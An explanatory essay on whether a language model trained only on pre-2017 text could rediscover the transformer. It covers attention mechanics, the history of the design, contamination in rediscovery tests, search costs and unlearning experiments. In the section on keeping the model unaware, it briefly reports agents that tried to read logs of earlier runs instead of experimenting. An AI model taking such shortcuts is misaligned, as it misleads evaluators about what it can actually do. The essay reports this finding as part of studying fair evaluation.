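# Could a Language Model Reinvent the Transformer Without Having Read About It?

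## The question, and how a transformer works

The transformer is the neural-network design behind today's language models, the programs that produce text by predicting one word after another. Eight researchers at Google published it in 2017 as a system for machine translation. Most earlier work on text used recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time, whereas a transformer processes all the words together. Language models now write software, run experiments and prove theorems. Would a capable model also arrive at the transformer if it had everything that machine-learning researchers had written by the end of 2016, and nothing later?

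Part of the question's appeal is practical, because people have already tested old ideas. A model will readily produce new ones, but finding out whether they are any good takes money, experts and time. A proposal on the web forum LessWrong starts from this observation. It suggests training a language model only on text up to 2016, asking it for a thousand improvements to network designs, and having a second AI, with no date limit, compare them with what people later invented. In May 2026, David Benrimoh, David Harel and three co-authors set out a stricter procedure, the "Einstein Test", in *Communications of the ACM*. A committee picks a historical breakthrough, and the AI system's builders don't know in advance which one. The committee assembles the knowledge that preceded the breakthrough and makes sure that the system has trained on nothing else. The system may ask for experimental data,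 which a team of experts supplies if scientists of the period had it or could have obtained it. To pass, the system must produce a solution formally equivalent to the historical one, or a better one.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has posed a version of this question about general relativity. In an early form, described in a TIME profile (2025), a system would have to come up with the theory from only the information that Einstein had. By February 2026 the test had a cutoff date. According to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* (2026), the system's training stops at 1911, and it then has to reach the theory, as Einstein did in 1915. Hassabis would count success as artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, described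 the test again in October, along with Hassabis's new forecast that AGI is two to three years away.

One clear advantage of the transformer over relativity, as a target for reinvention, is that a computer is enough to check it. In *Attention Is All You Need*, Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) trained the smaller version of their model in twelve hours on a single machine with eight graphics processors (GPUs). A disadvantage is that the transformer is an assembly of parts rather than a single equation to match, and some of those parts could be replaced by others without much loss. Judging whether a model has reinvented the transformer therefore requires knowing what the parts are and what each is for.

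### Recurrent networks, and attention as a repair

A neural network computes with numbers, so it first turns each word into a vector, a list of perhaps several hundred numbers. Training adjusts these vectors until words with similar uses have similar vectors. Gundersen's *A History of Large Language Models* explains that this improved on older models, which estimated the next word from counts of short word sequences and so ignored all but the last few words.

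A recurrent network keeps a running memory in an extra vector, the hidden state, instead of using a fixed window. Given the sentence "Rex hurt himself", it combines a blank state with the vector for "Rex" to get a first state h₁, then h₁ with "hurt" to get h₂, then h₂ with "himself" to get h₃. In general hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, xₜ), where xₜ is the vector for the t-th word and f is the same small network at every step.

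Both weaknesses of the design follow from that formula. The first is that training is slow. Nobody can compute h₃ before h₂, or h₂ before h₁. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) points out that the same holds in reverse for backpropagation, the pass through the network that works out how to correct each weight. Training time therefore grows in proportion to the length of the text, even though the whole text is available from the start and a GPU could handle thousands of calculations at once. The GPU can process other sentences at the same time, but when the sentences are long, memory limits how many fit.

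The other weakness is that recurrent networks have trouble connecting distant words. In a fifty-word sentence, information from the first word has to pass through 49 updates of the hidden state to reach the last, and during training the correction has to pass back through the same 49. If each update preserved nine tenths of a signal, only about 0.6 percent would remain at the end. The LSTM, the best-known recurrent network, eases the problem with learned gates that let part of the memory through almost unchanged, but the signal still has to pass through every update.

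The difficulty was especially serious in translation. The usual system had two recurrent networks. An encoder read the source sentence, and a decoder wrote the translation starting from the encoder's last hidden state, so a single vector had to hold the entire sentence. Attention was introduced to fix this. *Machine Learning* (2025) credits its first implementation to a translation system named RNNSearch, in which the encoder keeps all its hidden states. Before writing each word, the decoder scores each of these states against its current state, converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted average of the encoder's states. When it is about to write the French for "dog", it can draw directly on the state at "dog", however far back that is. A small neural network computes the scores, a method called additive attention.

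This solved the problem of distance between the two sentences, but the recurrent networks underneath still ran step by step. That made them slow to train and to use, as *Word Alignment in the Era of Deep Learning* (2022) notes. Vaswani and colleagues removed the recurrent networks and kept the attention.

### The parts of a transformer

A transformer has no recurrent network to carry information between the words of a sentence, so it uses self-attention, in which each position takes a weighted average over the positions of its own sequence. The network multiplies each word's vector by three learned matrices to get three new vectors: a query, a key and a value. Roughly, the query encodes what kind of information would be useful at this position, the key encodes what kind of information the position has, and the value is the information itself. The score between two positions is the dot product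 of one's query with the other's key, which is calculated by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results.

The whole operation fits in one line:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

Q, K and V are tables whose rows are the queries, keys and values of all the words. QKᵀ is the table of every dot product between a query and a key, and d is the number of entries in a query or key vector. Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of the results in its row, which turns each row into positive weights that add up to one. Multiplying these weights by V gives the weighted averages of the values.

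In the "Rex hurt himself" example, suppose each vector has four entries, so √d = 2, and the query at "himself" is (2, 1, 0, 1). The query and the other numbers in the example are arbitrary.

| Word | Key | Query · key | Divided by 2 | e to that power | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rex | (1, 1, 0, 1) | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.665 | (10, 0) |
| hurt | (0, 1, 2, −1) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.090 | (0, 10) |
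| himself | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.245 | (2, 2) |

The output at "himself" is 0.665 × (10, 0) + 0.090 × (0, 10) + 0.245 × (2, 2), or (7.14, 1.39). Most of it comes from "Rex", the word "himself" refers to. One matrix multiplication computes the outputs at "Rex", "hurt" and "himself" at the same time, and it could do the same for three thousand words. Information passes from any word to any other in a single step.

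Dividing by √d can decide whether a network trains. Without it, the weight on "Rex" would be 0.87 instead of 0.67, and the effect is far stronger with longer vectors. If the entries of queries and keys are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d, so at d = 64 a typical score is around 8 in size, and e⁸ is nearly 3,000. Softmax then puts almost all the weight on one word, and small changes to the scores hardly alter the output, so the gradients used for training are close to zero. Vaswani and colleagues suspected this was why unscaled dot products had done worse than additive attention at large d. They still wanted to use dot products because hardware runs matrix multiplications fast.

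A single weighted average also blends information that may be needed separately, such as a verb's subject for one purpose and its object for another. The transformer therefore runs several attention operations, called heads, in parallel, each with its own matrices for queries, keys and values. The original had eight heads, each producing a vector of length 64. These were joined end to end into a vector of length 512 and multiplied by one more matrix, and the whole operation took about as much computation as a single full-size head. Trained heads specialize to some degree. Vaswani and colleagues show two whose weights at the word "its" are sharply concentrated and appear to pick out what the word refers to.

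Self-attention ignores word order. If the words are shuffled, each one gets the same output as before, so self-attention alone can't distinguish "Rex bit Tom" from "Tom bit Rex". A recurrent network gets order from reading the words left to right, but a transformer needs a position signal, which its designers added to each word's vector before the first layer. The signal consisted of sines and cosines at many frequencies, with wavelengths from 2π up to 10,000 times that. They chose this pattern because the signal at a fixed distance from any position is a linear function of the signal at that position, which they thought would make relative distances easy to learn. They also tried learning a vector for each position, and the results were nearly identical.

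The remaining parts make it possible to stack attention operations. After attention, a small feed-forward network processes each position separately, expanding 512 numbers to 2,048, setting the negative ones to zero and compressing the result back to 512. A residual connection around each operation adds its input to its output, so the operation only has to learn a correction to what it receives. *Machine Learning* describes these connections as a substitute for the gates of a recurrent network, since they also give the training signal a direct path. Layer normalization then brings the numbers at each position back to a standard range. An attention operation and a feed-forward network, each with its residual connection and normalization, form one layer, and the original encoder had six layers.

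The decoder also had six, but with extra attention to the encoder's output, as in RNNSearch, and a mask. During training the decoder receives the full correct translation, so without the mask it could copy the next word instead of predicting it. The mask sets every score for a later position to minus infinity, which softmax turns into a weight of zero. Suppose the scaled scores at "hurt" were 1, 1 and 3, with the 3 for a later word. The weights would be about 0.11, 0.11 and 0.79 without the mask, and 0.5, 0.5 and 0 with it. Most current language models have no encoder and consist of one such masked stack, according to *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

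The number of scores grows with the square of the sequence's length. For a sequence of n words and vectors of length d, a self-attention layer takes on the order of n²d operations and a recurrent layer nd². At d = 512, self-attention takes about a tenth as many operations as recurrence for a sentence of 50 words, but about ten times as many for a text of 5,000 words. The sentences in translation were short, so self-attention took less computation. On the standard English-to-German test, the larger transformer scored 28.4 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations that runs to 100, and the smaller one scored 27.3. The best earlier result, 26.36, came from an ensemble of several networks whose training took about 23 times as much computation as the smaller transformer's, by the paper's estimate.

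### Three levels of rediscovery

A model that has never read about this design could "rediscover" it in several senses, some much harder than others. The easiest is to state the idea. A footnote in the 2017 paper credits Jakob Uszkoreit with proposing to replace recurrent networks with self-attention, and a model could write that proposal in one sentence. The LessWrong procedure would count a success if one of a thousand suggestions contained a similar proposal, regardless of the other 999. That would be some evidence that the model can produce the idea, but very little evidence that it could have picked it out from the others.

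How much the sentence has to include is also debatable. *You Could've Invented Transformers*, by Gwern, imagines a history that runs from counts of word runs to the full transformer, with each design fixing a fault in the one before. Gwern calls the query-key-value form of attention the hardest step to motivate, and "Use attention everywhere" leaves that step out, at least for a model that starts without attention. Gwern also acknowledges that the real invention took a huge amount of trial and error. The imagined history is smoother partly because of hindsight, since it includes MLP-Mixer, a design from 2021, after the transformer.

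Building the model and showing a gain is harder. The same footnote credits Ashish Vaswani and Illia Polosukhin with the first working models, Noam Shazeer with scaled dot products, multiple heads and the position signal, and Niki Parmar with "countless model variants". The measurements in the paper suggest why so many variants were necessary. On the development data, the smaller transformer scored 0.9 BLEU lower with one head instead of eight, 1.2 lower without dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training so that it does not memorize its examples), and 2.1 lower with two layers instead of six. On a different test set, its lead over the best earlier ensemble was only about 0.9. So a researcher with exactly the right idea and one or two wrong settings might well have seen no improvement and dropped it, and an agent, a language model that writes code and runs experiments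 in a loop, could do the same. But this level is the easiest to grade, because graders only need to check whether the translation score goes up and don't have to decide whether sines and cosines are essential.

Reinventing the transformer also involves recognizing that the new design should replace the old one. In 2017 there were good reasons to doubt this. The amount of computation grows with the square of the input's length, and averaging loses resolution. A transformer also performs a fixed number of steps in sequence however long its input is, which, as *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* explains, provably puts some inherently sequential problems beyond a single pass. Vaswani and colleagues were confident enough to try the design on grammatical parsing, where it did well with hardly any tuning, and to announce plans for images, audio and video. But its later success surprised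 even people in the field. In a conversation at Stanford that McDowell (2026) introduced and published, Hassabis said that the effectiveness of transformers for language was probably the only scientific surprise of the past fifteen years. To test for this kind of recognition, we would have to see whether a model that gets a good first translation score keeps improving the translator or drops its other lines of work and tries the design on everything. Neither the LessWrong proposal nor the Einstein Test includes this.

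### Keeping the model unaware

These levels mean nothing if the model has already read the answer, and every capable model has read it many times. Contamination is any route by which a hidden answer reaches the model. Training data is the most obvious route, and the prompt is another. Bilder (2025), in *AI Like It's 1930*, proposes a model trained on text from before 1930 and adds a rule that users may not put any later term or idea into their questions. The Einstein Test raises a similar concern about guidance that stresses just those facts that hindsight shows to have mattered. For the transformer, a tester who asks how to translate "without recurrence" has given away half of the invention. Tools are a third route. ARIA (2026), a British research funding agency, set agents to work out the rules of simulated worlds and found that when logs of earlier runs were within reach, the agents sometimes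 tried to read those instead of experimenting.

Asking a model to pretend it doesn't know something does not help. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) gave nine models 470 forecasting questions and told them to use only what was known before a certain date, but the instruction did not make them answer as if they lacked later knowledge. *AInstein*, by Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, takes a more interesting approach. It restates well-known discoveries as puzzles without the vocabulary of their field, which makes it harder for a model to recite the answer. But the model has still learned the answer, so success may mean only that it recognized the puzzle.

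That leaves three ways to get a model that really lacks the knowledge. One is unlearning, which means training a finished model further to remove the knowledge. The tester keeps a modern, capable system, but the transformer is hard to remove because nearly everything written about language models since 2017 presupposes it. Unlearning can remove the name and still leave the idea implicit in what the model has learned about its consequences.

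Another approach is to keep the information out of training from the start by training a vintage model, one whose training text all comes from before a chosen date. If the text is dated correctly, this is the cleanest of the three approaches. But the model is less capable because it also loses everything else written after that date, and there may be too little text left to train a strong model. The LessWrong proposal would fill the gap for early periods with text written by a present-day AI that leaves out later information, but that AI has itself been trained on the answer and could leak it into the text.

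Another option is to leave the model unchanged and test it on results newer than its knowledge cutoff, the date after which nothing is meant to be in the training data. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that companies state these dates to help users and don't guarantee them. One model, whose system prompt gave its cutoff as November 2023, produced information about a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi on the 15th of that month, which had been public knowledge only since the 8th. Because the true cutoff can be a few months later than the stated one, the safe choice is to use results published after the model's release, provided that nobody has since added news to its system prompt. The tester can then use a model at full strength, with an answer it cannot have read in training. But the transformer dates from 2017, so the experiment has to concern some other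 discovery, probably a smaller one, and whatever it shows about reinventing the transformer is an inference from that case.

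## What each starting point leaves to be invented

How hard it is for a model to reinvent the transformer depends on what else was in its training data. By the end of 2016 researchers had published nearly every part of the design, though mostly in separate papers and for other purposes. A model trained on those papers has far less left to invent than one trained only on the methods of the 1990s. The size of that difference is partly documented, because people have already invented the transformer once.

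### The parts already in print

The oldest close relative of self-attention is the fast weight network, in which one network computes changes to the weights of another while the input is still arriving. Jürgen Schmidhuber described it in a technical report at the Technical University of Munich. *Five Months in Munich*, a June 2026 newsletter essay by akmaier, dates the report to 26 March 1991. In June 1991 Schmidhuber's student Sepp Hochreiter submitted a thesis explaining why training signals fade or explode in deep and recurrent networks. The LSTM grew out of efforts to fix this problem. Schmidhuber's *Deep Learning* (2019), a history of his own lab that he still updates, dates the first technical report on the LSTM to 1995, the main paper to 1997 and the version in general use to 1999–2000. By 2016–17 Google Translate ran on a pair of connected LSTMs.

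*Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014) introduced attention to translation with RNNSearch, a model built because neural translation got rapidly worse as sentences got longer. Trained on sentences of up to 50 words, RNNSearch scored 26.75 BLEU on English-to-French, against 17.82 for a comparable network without attention. Trained on sentences of up to 30 words, it scored 21.50, still higher than the network without attention trained on the longer sentences. *Effective Approaches to Attention-based Neural Machine Translation* (Luong, Pham and Manning, 2015) reported a gain of 5.0 BLEU between English and German with a version of attention that uses only some of the source words at a time. Attention improved translation from its first uses and soon became a normal part of translation systems.

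The parts that let networks grow deep came next. Akmaier dates Highway Networks, whose gates let a signal skip a layer, to May 2015, and ResNet, which made the skip a plain residual connection, to December. Layer normalization appeared in 2016. In the same year, Ankur Parikh, Uszkoreit and two colleagues used attention without a recurrent network to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In October 2016, a system called ByteNet translated without recurrence by using convolutions, small filters that slide along a sentence and can process every position at the same time. Nobody had yet published a translation system that used attention, rather than recurrence or convolutions, both to process the source sentence and to produce the translation.

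Moving the cutoff date by a few months changes how much the model has to invent. Between January and May 2017, Denny Britz and colleagues reported a weakness of unscaled dot products that dividing by √d fixes. In May, Facebook released ConvS2S, a convolutional translator that used a learned vector for each position and scored higher than Google's recurrent system on English-to-German translation. Vaswani and colleagues cited both papers when they published the transformer in June. Training text that ends at the end of May 2017 instead of the end of December 2016 therefore gives the model a reason for the scaling factor, a position signal it can reuse, and further evidence that translation doesn't need recurrence.

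### The claim that the transformer dates from 1991

Schmidhuber says his lab's 1991 publication on fast weights contained the principles of the transformer, in a form he now calls the "Unnormalized Linear Transformer". *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber, 2021) provides technical support for this claim.

Without the softmax (and the scaling by √d), the output of self-attention for a query q is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its raw score. That sum can be regrouped:

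(k₁·q)v₁ + (k₂·q)v₂ + … = (v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + …)q

The bracket on the right is a matrix. Each word adds one term vkᵀ to it, a table of every product between an entry of v and an entry of k. Multiplying the matrix by the query then gives the result. A fast weight network works in the same way. For each input, its slow part computes two vectors and adds the table of their products to the fast weights. The network then multiplies the fast weights by the input to get the output.

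The two routes agree in the "Rex hurt himself" example. The three words together produce a matrix with rows (12, 10, 2, 10) and (2, 10, 22, −10), and multiplying it by the query (2, 1, 0, 1) gives (44, 4). Using the raw scores 4, 0 and 2 gives the same result, since 4 × (10, 0) + 0 × (0, 10) + 2 × (2, 2) = (44, 4).

The correspondence isn't complete. The 1991 network used the input itself instead of a separate query, and it passed its matrix through another function after every update. It also lacked the softmax, which is probably the most important difference. The matrix above has eight entries however long the sentence gets, so the work per word stays constant, which is why researchers revived the idea around 2020 for long texts. But such a matrix can keep only as many keys separate as a key has entries. If keys have four entries, a fifth key must overlap with the others, and reading out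 one value then brings in pieces of the other values. The standard transformer avoids this by storing every key and value separately, but its total work grows with the square of the text's length.

Akmaier accepts the equivalence for the linear form but credits the 2017 team with a new combination of scaled attention, heads, position information, normalization and training recipe that suited the hardware and worked on real text. Nobody could have demonstrated that such a system worked in 1991, when by Schmidhuber's estimate computers were about a million times slower for the same price. Much of the disagreement is about whether to credit the mechanism or the working system.

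Anyone grading a rediscovery test has to decide whether fast weights count as a transformer. If they do, the training data of a model trained on text up to 2016 already contains the answer, and the model's success is recall. The data may also contain the connection to attention, which Schlag and colleagues note that Jimmy Ba and co-authors had pointed out in 2016. If fast weights don't count, proposing attention without the softmax isn't enough to pass, and the model has to assemble the combination and show that it outperforms the alternatives. The stricter standard seems better, because in the 26 years after the 1991 report, nobody turned it into a system that beat recurrent networks at translation.

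### How the 2017 team arrived at it

In a podcast from the venture capital firm a16z, Uszkoreit traced the beginning to about two years before the paper. Google's first neural translator learned so slowly that, to his knowledge, the company never trained it on all its translation data. Web search problems came with a thousand to ten thousand times more text, and on these his group kept finding that very simple networks, which averaged the words of a query and discarded their order, beat LSTMs. Such a network can't tell "all restaurants nearby except Italian" from "all Italian restaurants except nearby". But it trained 10 to 20 times faster, sometimes 100 times, so it could learn from far more examples. The group concluded that there had to be a network that processed words in parallel and could still relate them to each other.

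Chance also played a part. Shazeer was frustrated with LSTMs because a processor multiplying a single vector by a weight matrix spends 99 percent of the time fetching the matrix from memory. In The Batch's interview *AI Transformed*, he recalled hearing colleagues in a hallway say that they should replace LSTMs with attention, and answering "Heck yeah!" The parts that the paper credits to him thus came from someone who joined after overhearing a conversation. Llion Jones, another of the eight, said at a 2024 NVIDIA panel that late in the work the team started removing parts of the model to see how much worse it would get, and were surprised when it got better.

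These are recollections by people whose project succeeded, and people tend to remember such projects as more orderly than they were. Still, Uszkoreit rejects the idea that the design came from one big insight. He lists a fast code library, earlier attention models and improvements to optimizers, and doubts that anyone was a leading expert in all of them. Beyer, in *Intro Transformers*, a set of lecture slides, notes that "non-local" networks in computer vision and "relational" networks in reinforcement learning appeared at almost the same time with similar content. The timing doesn't prove that the groups worked independently, but it fits the view that the central idea was within reach of people who had read the literature of 2016. Most of the field was still working on other designs. When Uszkoreit (2017), in *Transformer*, announced the design on Google's blog that August, he described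 recurrent networks as the core of the leading approaches to language.

The results made the case for changing over, though less uniformly than the headline score suggests. The larger model trained for three and a half days on the same eight GPUs as the smaller one. Vaswani and colleagues compared both with earlier systems on two language pairs:

| System | English–German BLEU | Operations | English–French BLEU | Operations |
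|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's recurrent system (GNMT) | 24.6 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 39.92 | 1.4 × 10²⁰ |
| ConvS2S | 25.16 | 9.6 × 10¹⁸ | 40.46 | 1.5 × 10²⁰ |
| Mixture of experts | 26.03 | 2.0 × 10¹⁹ | 40.56 | 1.2 × 10²⁰ |
| ConvS2S ensemble | 26.36 | 7.7 × 10¹⁹ | 41.29 | 1.2 × 10²¹ |
| Smaller transformer | 27.3 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ | 38.1 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ |
| Larger transformer | 28.4 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 41.8 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |

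The team estimated the operation counts by multiplying training time by the number of GPUs and the speed each GPU could sustain, so idle time counts as computation. The smaller transformer's lead on German didn't extend to French, where it scored lower than every earlier system in the comparison, all of which had used at least 30 times as much computation. A researcher who had tested only the smaller model on French and looked only at BLEU would have concluded that self-attention didn't work.

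### Three places to start

The table uses the historical record to show what a model would still have to invent from each starting point. It assumes that the model's reading ends at the same date as the methods it starts with, which is early 2014 for the recurrent language model and the end of 2016 for the translation system.

| Starting point | What the model has | What it still has to invent |
|---|---|---|
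| Classical machine learning | Counts of short word sequences (n-grams); support vector machines, which separate two classes of examples by the widest possible margin | Learned word vectors; a neural network that predicts words; a way to train deep networks; everything in the rows below |
| Plain recurrent language model | Word vectors, backpropagation, an LSTM that predicts the next word | Attention in any form; residual connections; layer normalization; everything in the row below |
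| 2016 translation system | An encoder and decoder with attention between them; papers on residual connections, layer normalization, attention without recurrence and translation without recurrence | Self-attention as the only link between positions; separate queries, keys and values for it; scaling by √d; several heads; a position signal; settings under which it all trains |

The table is misleading when an agent has read about more advanced designs than the one in its starting code. An agent given an LSTM program and every paper up to 2016 has the translation system's starting point. To test the recurrent starting point, a tester also has to remove RNNSearch and its successors from the training text.

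A model starting from the 2016 system would mostly have to recombine published parts and delete one. That isn't trivial, because the transformer took 33 months to appear after attention in translation became public in September 2014, even though attention was popular. A model that managed it would show that it can choose among known parts, adjust them and test the result, but it wouldn't show that it could get from word counts to the idea that a network should learn its own representation of each word.

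The number of steps alone greatly affects a model's chance of success. Gwern's imagined history, which begins with n-grams, takes roughly ten: learned word vectors, a small neural network over a fixed window, filters shared across positions, wider filters, mixing of all positions, residual connections, mixing that depends on the words themselves, self-attention, position signals and multiple heads. Suppose a model takes each step with a probability of 0.7, independently of the others. It would complete two steps in 49 percent of attempts and ten in about 3 percent. A tester who observed only the two-step case would see a success rate near one half and would not learn how fast it falls as steps are added.

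The early steps also differ in kind, because some of them lowered the score at first. Gwern's smooth sequence leaves this out. Bahdanau and colleagues' best attention network, trained until it stopped improving, scored 28.45 on the full English-to-French test, while Moses, a conventional system that pieced translations together from a table of phrases, scored 33.30. The network was ahead only on sentences made up entirely of words in its vocabulary, by 36.15 to 35.63. An agent that started from phrase tables and kept only changes that raised the score would have dropped neural translation in 2014. Adding attention to the recurrent network, by contrast, raised the score by nearly nine points straight away.

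For the same reasons, a model's failure from the classical starting point would be only weak evidence that it would fail from 2016. Some programs for designing networks have started with even less, just basic arithmetic, but they worked by testing and selecting among enormous numbers of candidates, which is a different ability from reasoning from existing research.

### What the wording of the task gives away

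Suppose the tester chooses the 2016 translation system as the starting point and asks the model to "improve this translation system." The comparison of earlier systems shows that good researchers with that goal added reinforcement learning, combined several trained networks into an ensemble, built a mixture of experts (a network with many sub-networks, only a few of which process each input), or switched to convolutions. All of these can raise BLEU, so a model could carry out the request very well without proposing anything like self-attention.

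Asking a model to "remove the step-by-step bottleneck" rules out recurrence, the one part of the 2016 system that the transformer lacks, and nearly everything else on the list above except convolutions. The papers of 2016 describe two ways of processing all positions together, convolution and attention. A model trained on those papers would have an even chance of taking the right direction if it picked between the two at random. Much of the discovery was in choosing the problem, which the tester has already done for the model.

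Naming sequential computation as the bottleneck helps even a well-read model, because it singles out the fault that led to the transformer from dozens of others in translation systems, such as rare words, small vocabularies and clumsy search for the best output. The model could have found all of these faults in its training text, including the bottleneck. Vaswani and colleagues name three earlier projects that also aimed to reduce sequential computation, and two of them, ByteNet and the Extended Neural GPU, date from 2016. A model that knows only the plain LSTM would still have to invent a replacement after being told the fault. Researchers have begun to measure hints in bits, which makes it possible to compare two wordings.

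The scoring rule in a request can also reveal part of the answer. Scoring by BLEU per GPU-hour penalizes recurrent networks for training slowly, which is the main complaint against them, so an agent that only tries to raise its score will tend toward parallel designs. Scoring by BLEU after unlimited training removes that penalty. Supplying a code library with ready-made layer normalization and residual connections has a similar effect to scoring by GPU-hour. Tests with these hints are still useful, since human researchers also work with goals, metrics and libraries that other people chose. But two tests of the same model can give opposite results because their wording differs by a phrase, so a report of success has to include the full prompt and the scoring code.

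### The cost of searching, and what a small search misses

Computers are now fast enough that computing power needn't determine whether a model could reinvent the transformer. If one current GPU performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, the smaller transformer's 3.3 × 10¹⁸ operations take 8,250 seconds, or about 2.3 hours, and 1,000 trials of that size take about 2,300 GPU-hours. A machine with eight such GPUs would finish in about 12 days. The machine that the 2017 team used took 12 hours per trial, so it would have needed 500 days. The actual time on current GPUs would be somewhat longer, because small networks seldom use a large GPU's full capacity and recurrent baselines use even less of it.

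A thousand trials are plenty for a researcher with good guesses but far too few for a blind search. Ten design decisions with three options each allow 59,049 combinations, and testing them all at full size would take about 135,000 GPU-hours. Running each trial with a hundredth of the computation reduces it to 83 seconds, but also shrinks the transformer's lead.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) compared how much computation LSTMs and modern transformers need to reach the same loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next word. They trained both on web text, in sizes from 1.6 million weights up to 20.5 million for the LSTMs and 29 million for the transformers. At a loss that a transformer reaches with about 10¹⁵ operations, under three seconds of work for the GPU assumed above, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation.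 At a lower loss it needed 29 times as much. They put the factor at about 77 for the computing budgets of 2017, and by extrapolation at 352 for those of 2023, with an early style of transformer.

The factor grows because the two designs improve at different rates. For each, the part of the loss that more training can remove is roughly A × C^(−α), where C is computation and A and α are constants of the design. If two designs have the same α, one needs a fixed multiple of the other's computation at every scale. The transformer's α is larger, so the multiple grows with scale. By contrast, most of the refinements researchers added to the transformer after 2017 individually save less than a factor of two in computation, and together they hardly change α.

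A small search could still miss an eightfold advantage. The transformers behind that figure had those later refinements and carefully tuned learning rates, and an agent's first attempt would have neither. Gundlach and colleagues also found it nearly impossible to scale up a transformer trained with plain gradient descent and batches of more than 128 examples. They needed Adam, a 2014 method that adjusts the step size for each weight separately, so the wrong optimizer alone could make the right network fail. The advantage is also harder to see on short texts. Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI reported in their 2020 paper on scaling laws that LSTMs predicted words near the start of a passage about as well as transformers did and fell behind only further on. Uszkoreit's group also got its first clue from search data that no outside researcher had.

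A small test can sometimes show the transformer's advantage. With only 40,000 training sentences, the 2017 transformer outscored an established grammatical parser. Earlier recurrent encoder–decoder networks had failed to do so with that little data. The larger multiples are also uncertain. Little research exists on how best to scale an LSTM, so better settings might narrow the gap, and the extrapolation to 2023 is sensitive to small errors in α. However, Gundlach and colleagues count operations rather than hours, which leaves out the transformer's advantage in keeping a GPU busy. Measured in an agent's working time, the lead would probably be larger than the one they report.

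Gundlach and colleagues also raise the possibility that some designs do worse than their rivals at small scale but better at large scale. An agent could guard against missing one by running each candidate at two sizes and comparing rates of improvement as well as scores. Testing 1,000 candidates at both a hundredth and a tenth of full size would take about 250 GPU-hours, and running the 50 most promising at full size would take another 115. But ranking designs by how fast they improve with scale draws heavily on papers from December 2017 and 2020, so a model whose knowledge ends in 2016 would also have to invent this method.

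## Experiments that make a model forget an algorithm

Researchers developed unlearning to delete personal data, copyrighted text and dangerous instructions from trained models. *Unlearning as Ablation* (Yang, 2025) proposed using it to remove a scientific result and test whether the model can derive that result again. An ablation is an experiment that removes one part of a system to find out what the rest can do without it.

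The tester chooses a target, such as a theorem or an algorithm, and identifies its "forget-closure", which is everything that would reveal it: its proofs and code, paraphrases, intermediate lemmas, and longer chains of reasoning that lead back to it. The tester removes all of this, then checks the model with indirect questions, a search for traces in the network's internal states, and a short round of retraining to see whether the knowledge comes back. The model then receives a set of permitted axioms and tools and must produce either a proof that a program such as Lean accepts or code that passes hidden tests. Yang ran no experiments but suggested a pilot with the Knuth–Morris–Pratt algorithm (KMP), a fast way to find a word in a text.

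It is hard to decide where the forget-closure should end. Every theorem follows from the axioms, so a closure that held everything leading to the theorem would include the axioms, and the model would have nothing left to work from. Yang's pilot has this problem. The model is supposed to forget KMP and all its prerequisites, then derive fast string matching by, for example, reasoning about prefix functions. But a prefix function, a table of how far a pattern matches its own beginning, is the central device of KMP. Experimenters have to use judgment to decide what the model should forget, and their choice determines how hard the test is, just as the choice of starting point does for the transformer.

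### Removing one algorithm

*Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?* (Zhao, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports such an experiment. The first version, from April 2026, covered ten algorithms, and the revised version, from October, covers 20. It uses three open models: Qwen3-4B-Thinking and Qwen3-4B-Instruct, with 4 billion parameters each, and Gemma-4-12B, with 12 billion. Qwen3-4B-Thinking and Gemma-4-12B write out long reasoning before they answer. For each algorithm, the researchers made a separate copy of each model and had it unlearn that algorithm, which gave 60 copies in all.

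One of the 20 is Dijkstra's algorithm, which finds the shortest routes from one point in a network to all the others. In the sample problem that the models received, roads run from point 1 to points 2 (length 10) and 3 (length 5), from 3 to 2 (length 2), from 3 to 5 (length 9), from 2 to 4 (length 1) and from 5 to 4 (length 4). The algorithm starts with provisional distances of 10 for point 2 and 5 for point 3. It settles the nearest unsettled point, 3, and checks whether going through it shortens any other route. The distance to point 2 drops to 7, and point 5 gets a distance of 14. Settling point 2 then gives point 4 a distance of 8, so the final distances to points 1 through 5 are 0, 7, 5, 8 and 14. With N points and M roads, the algorithm takes about N² + M steps, because it scans at most N points in each round and checks each road once. The older Bellman–Ford algorithm goes through all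 the roads up to N − 1 times. That takes about N × M steps, which is far more when there are many roads.

Zhao and colleagues made a model forget an algorithm by using reinforcement learning, which strengthens behavior that earns a reward. They wrote 40 to 60 questions about each algorithm. Some named the algorithm and asked what it does, while others described a problem and asked how to solve it. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and a second language model graded them. A readable answer that showed no knowledge of the algorithm earned 1, and any other answer earned 0. The training method, GRPO, compares each answer's reward with the average for all 16 answers to the same question. If 4 of the 16 earn the reward, the average is 0.25, so those four are 0.75 above average and the other twelve are 0.25 below it. Training then makes answers like those four more likely. At the same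 time, the model trained on its own original answers to about 20,000 general questions so that it would not lose its other abilities. The two aims had equal weight in the loss.

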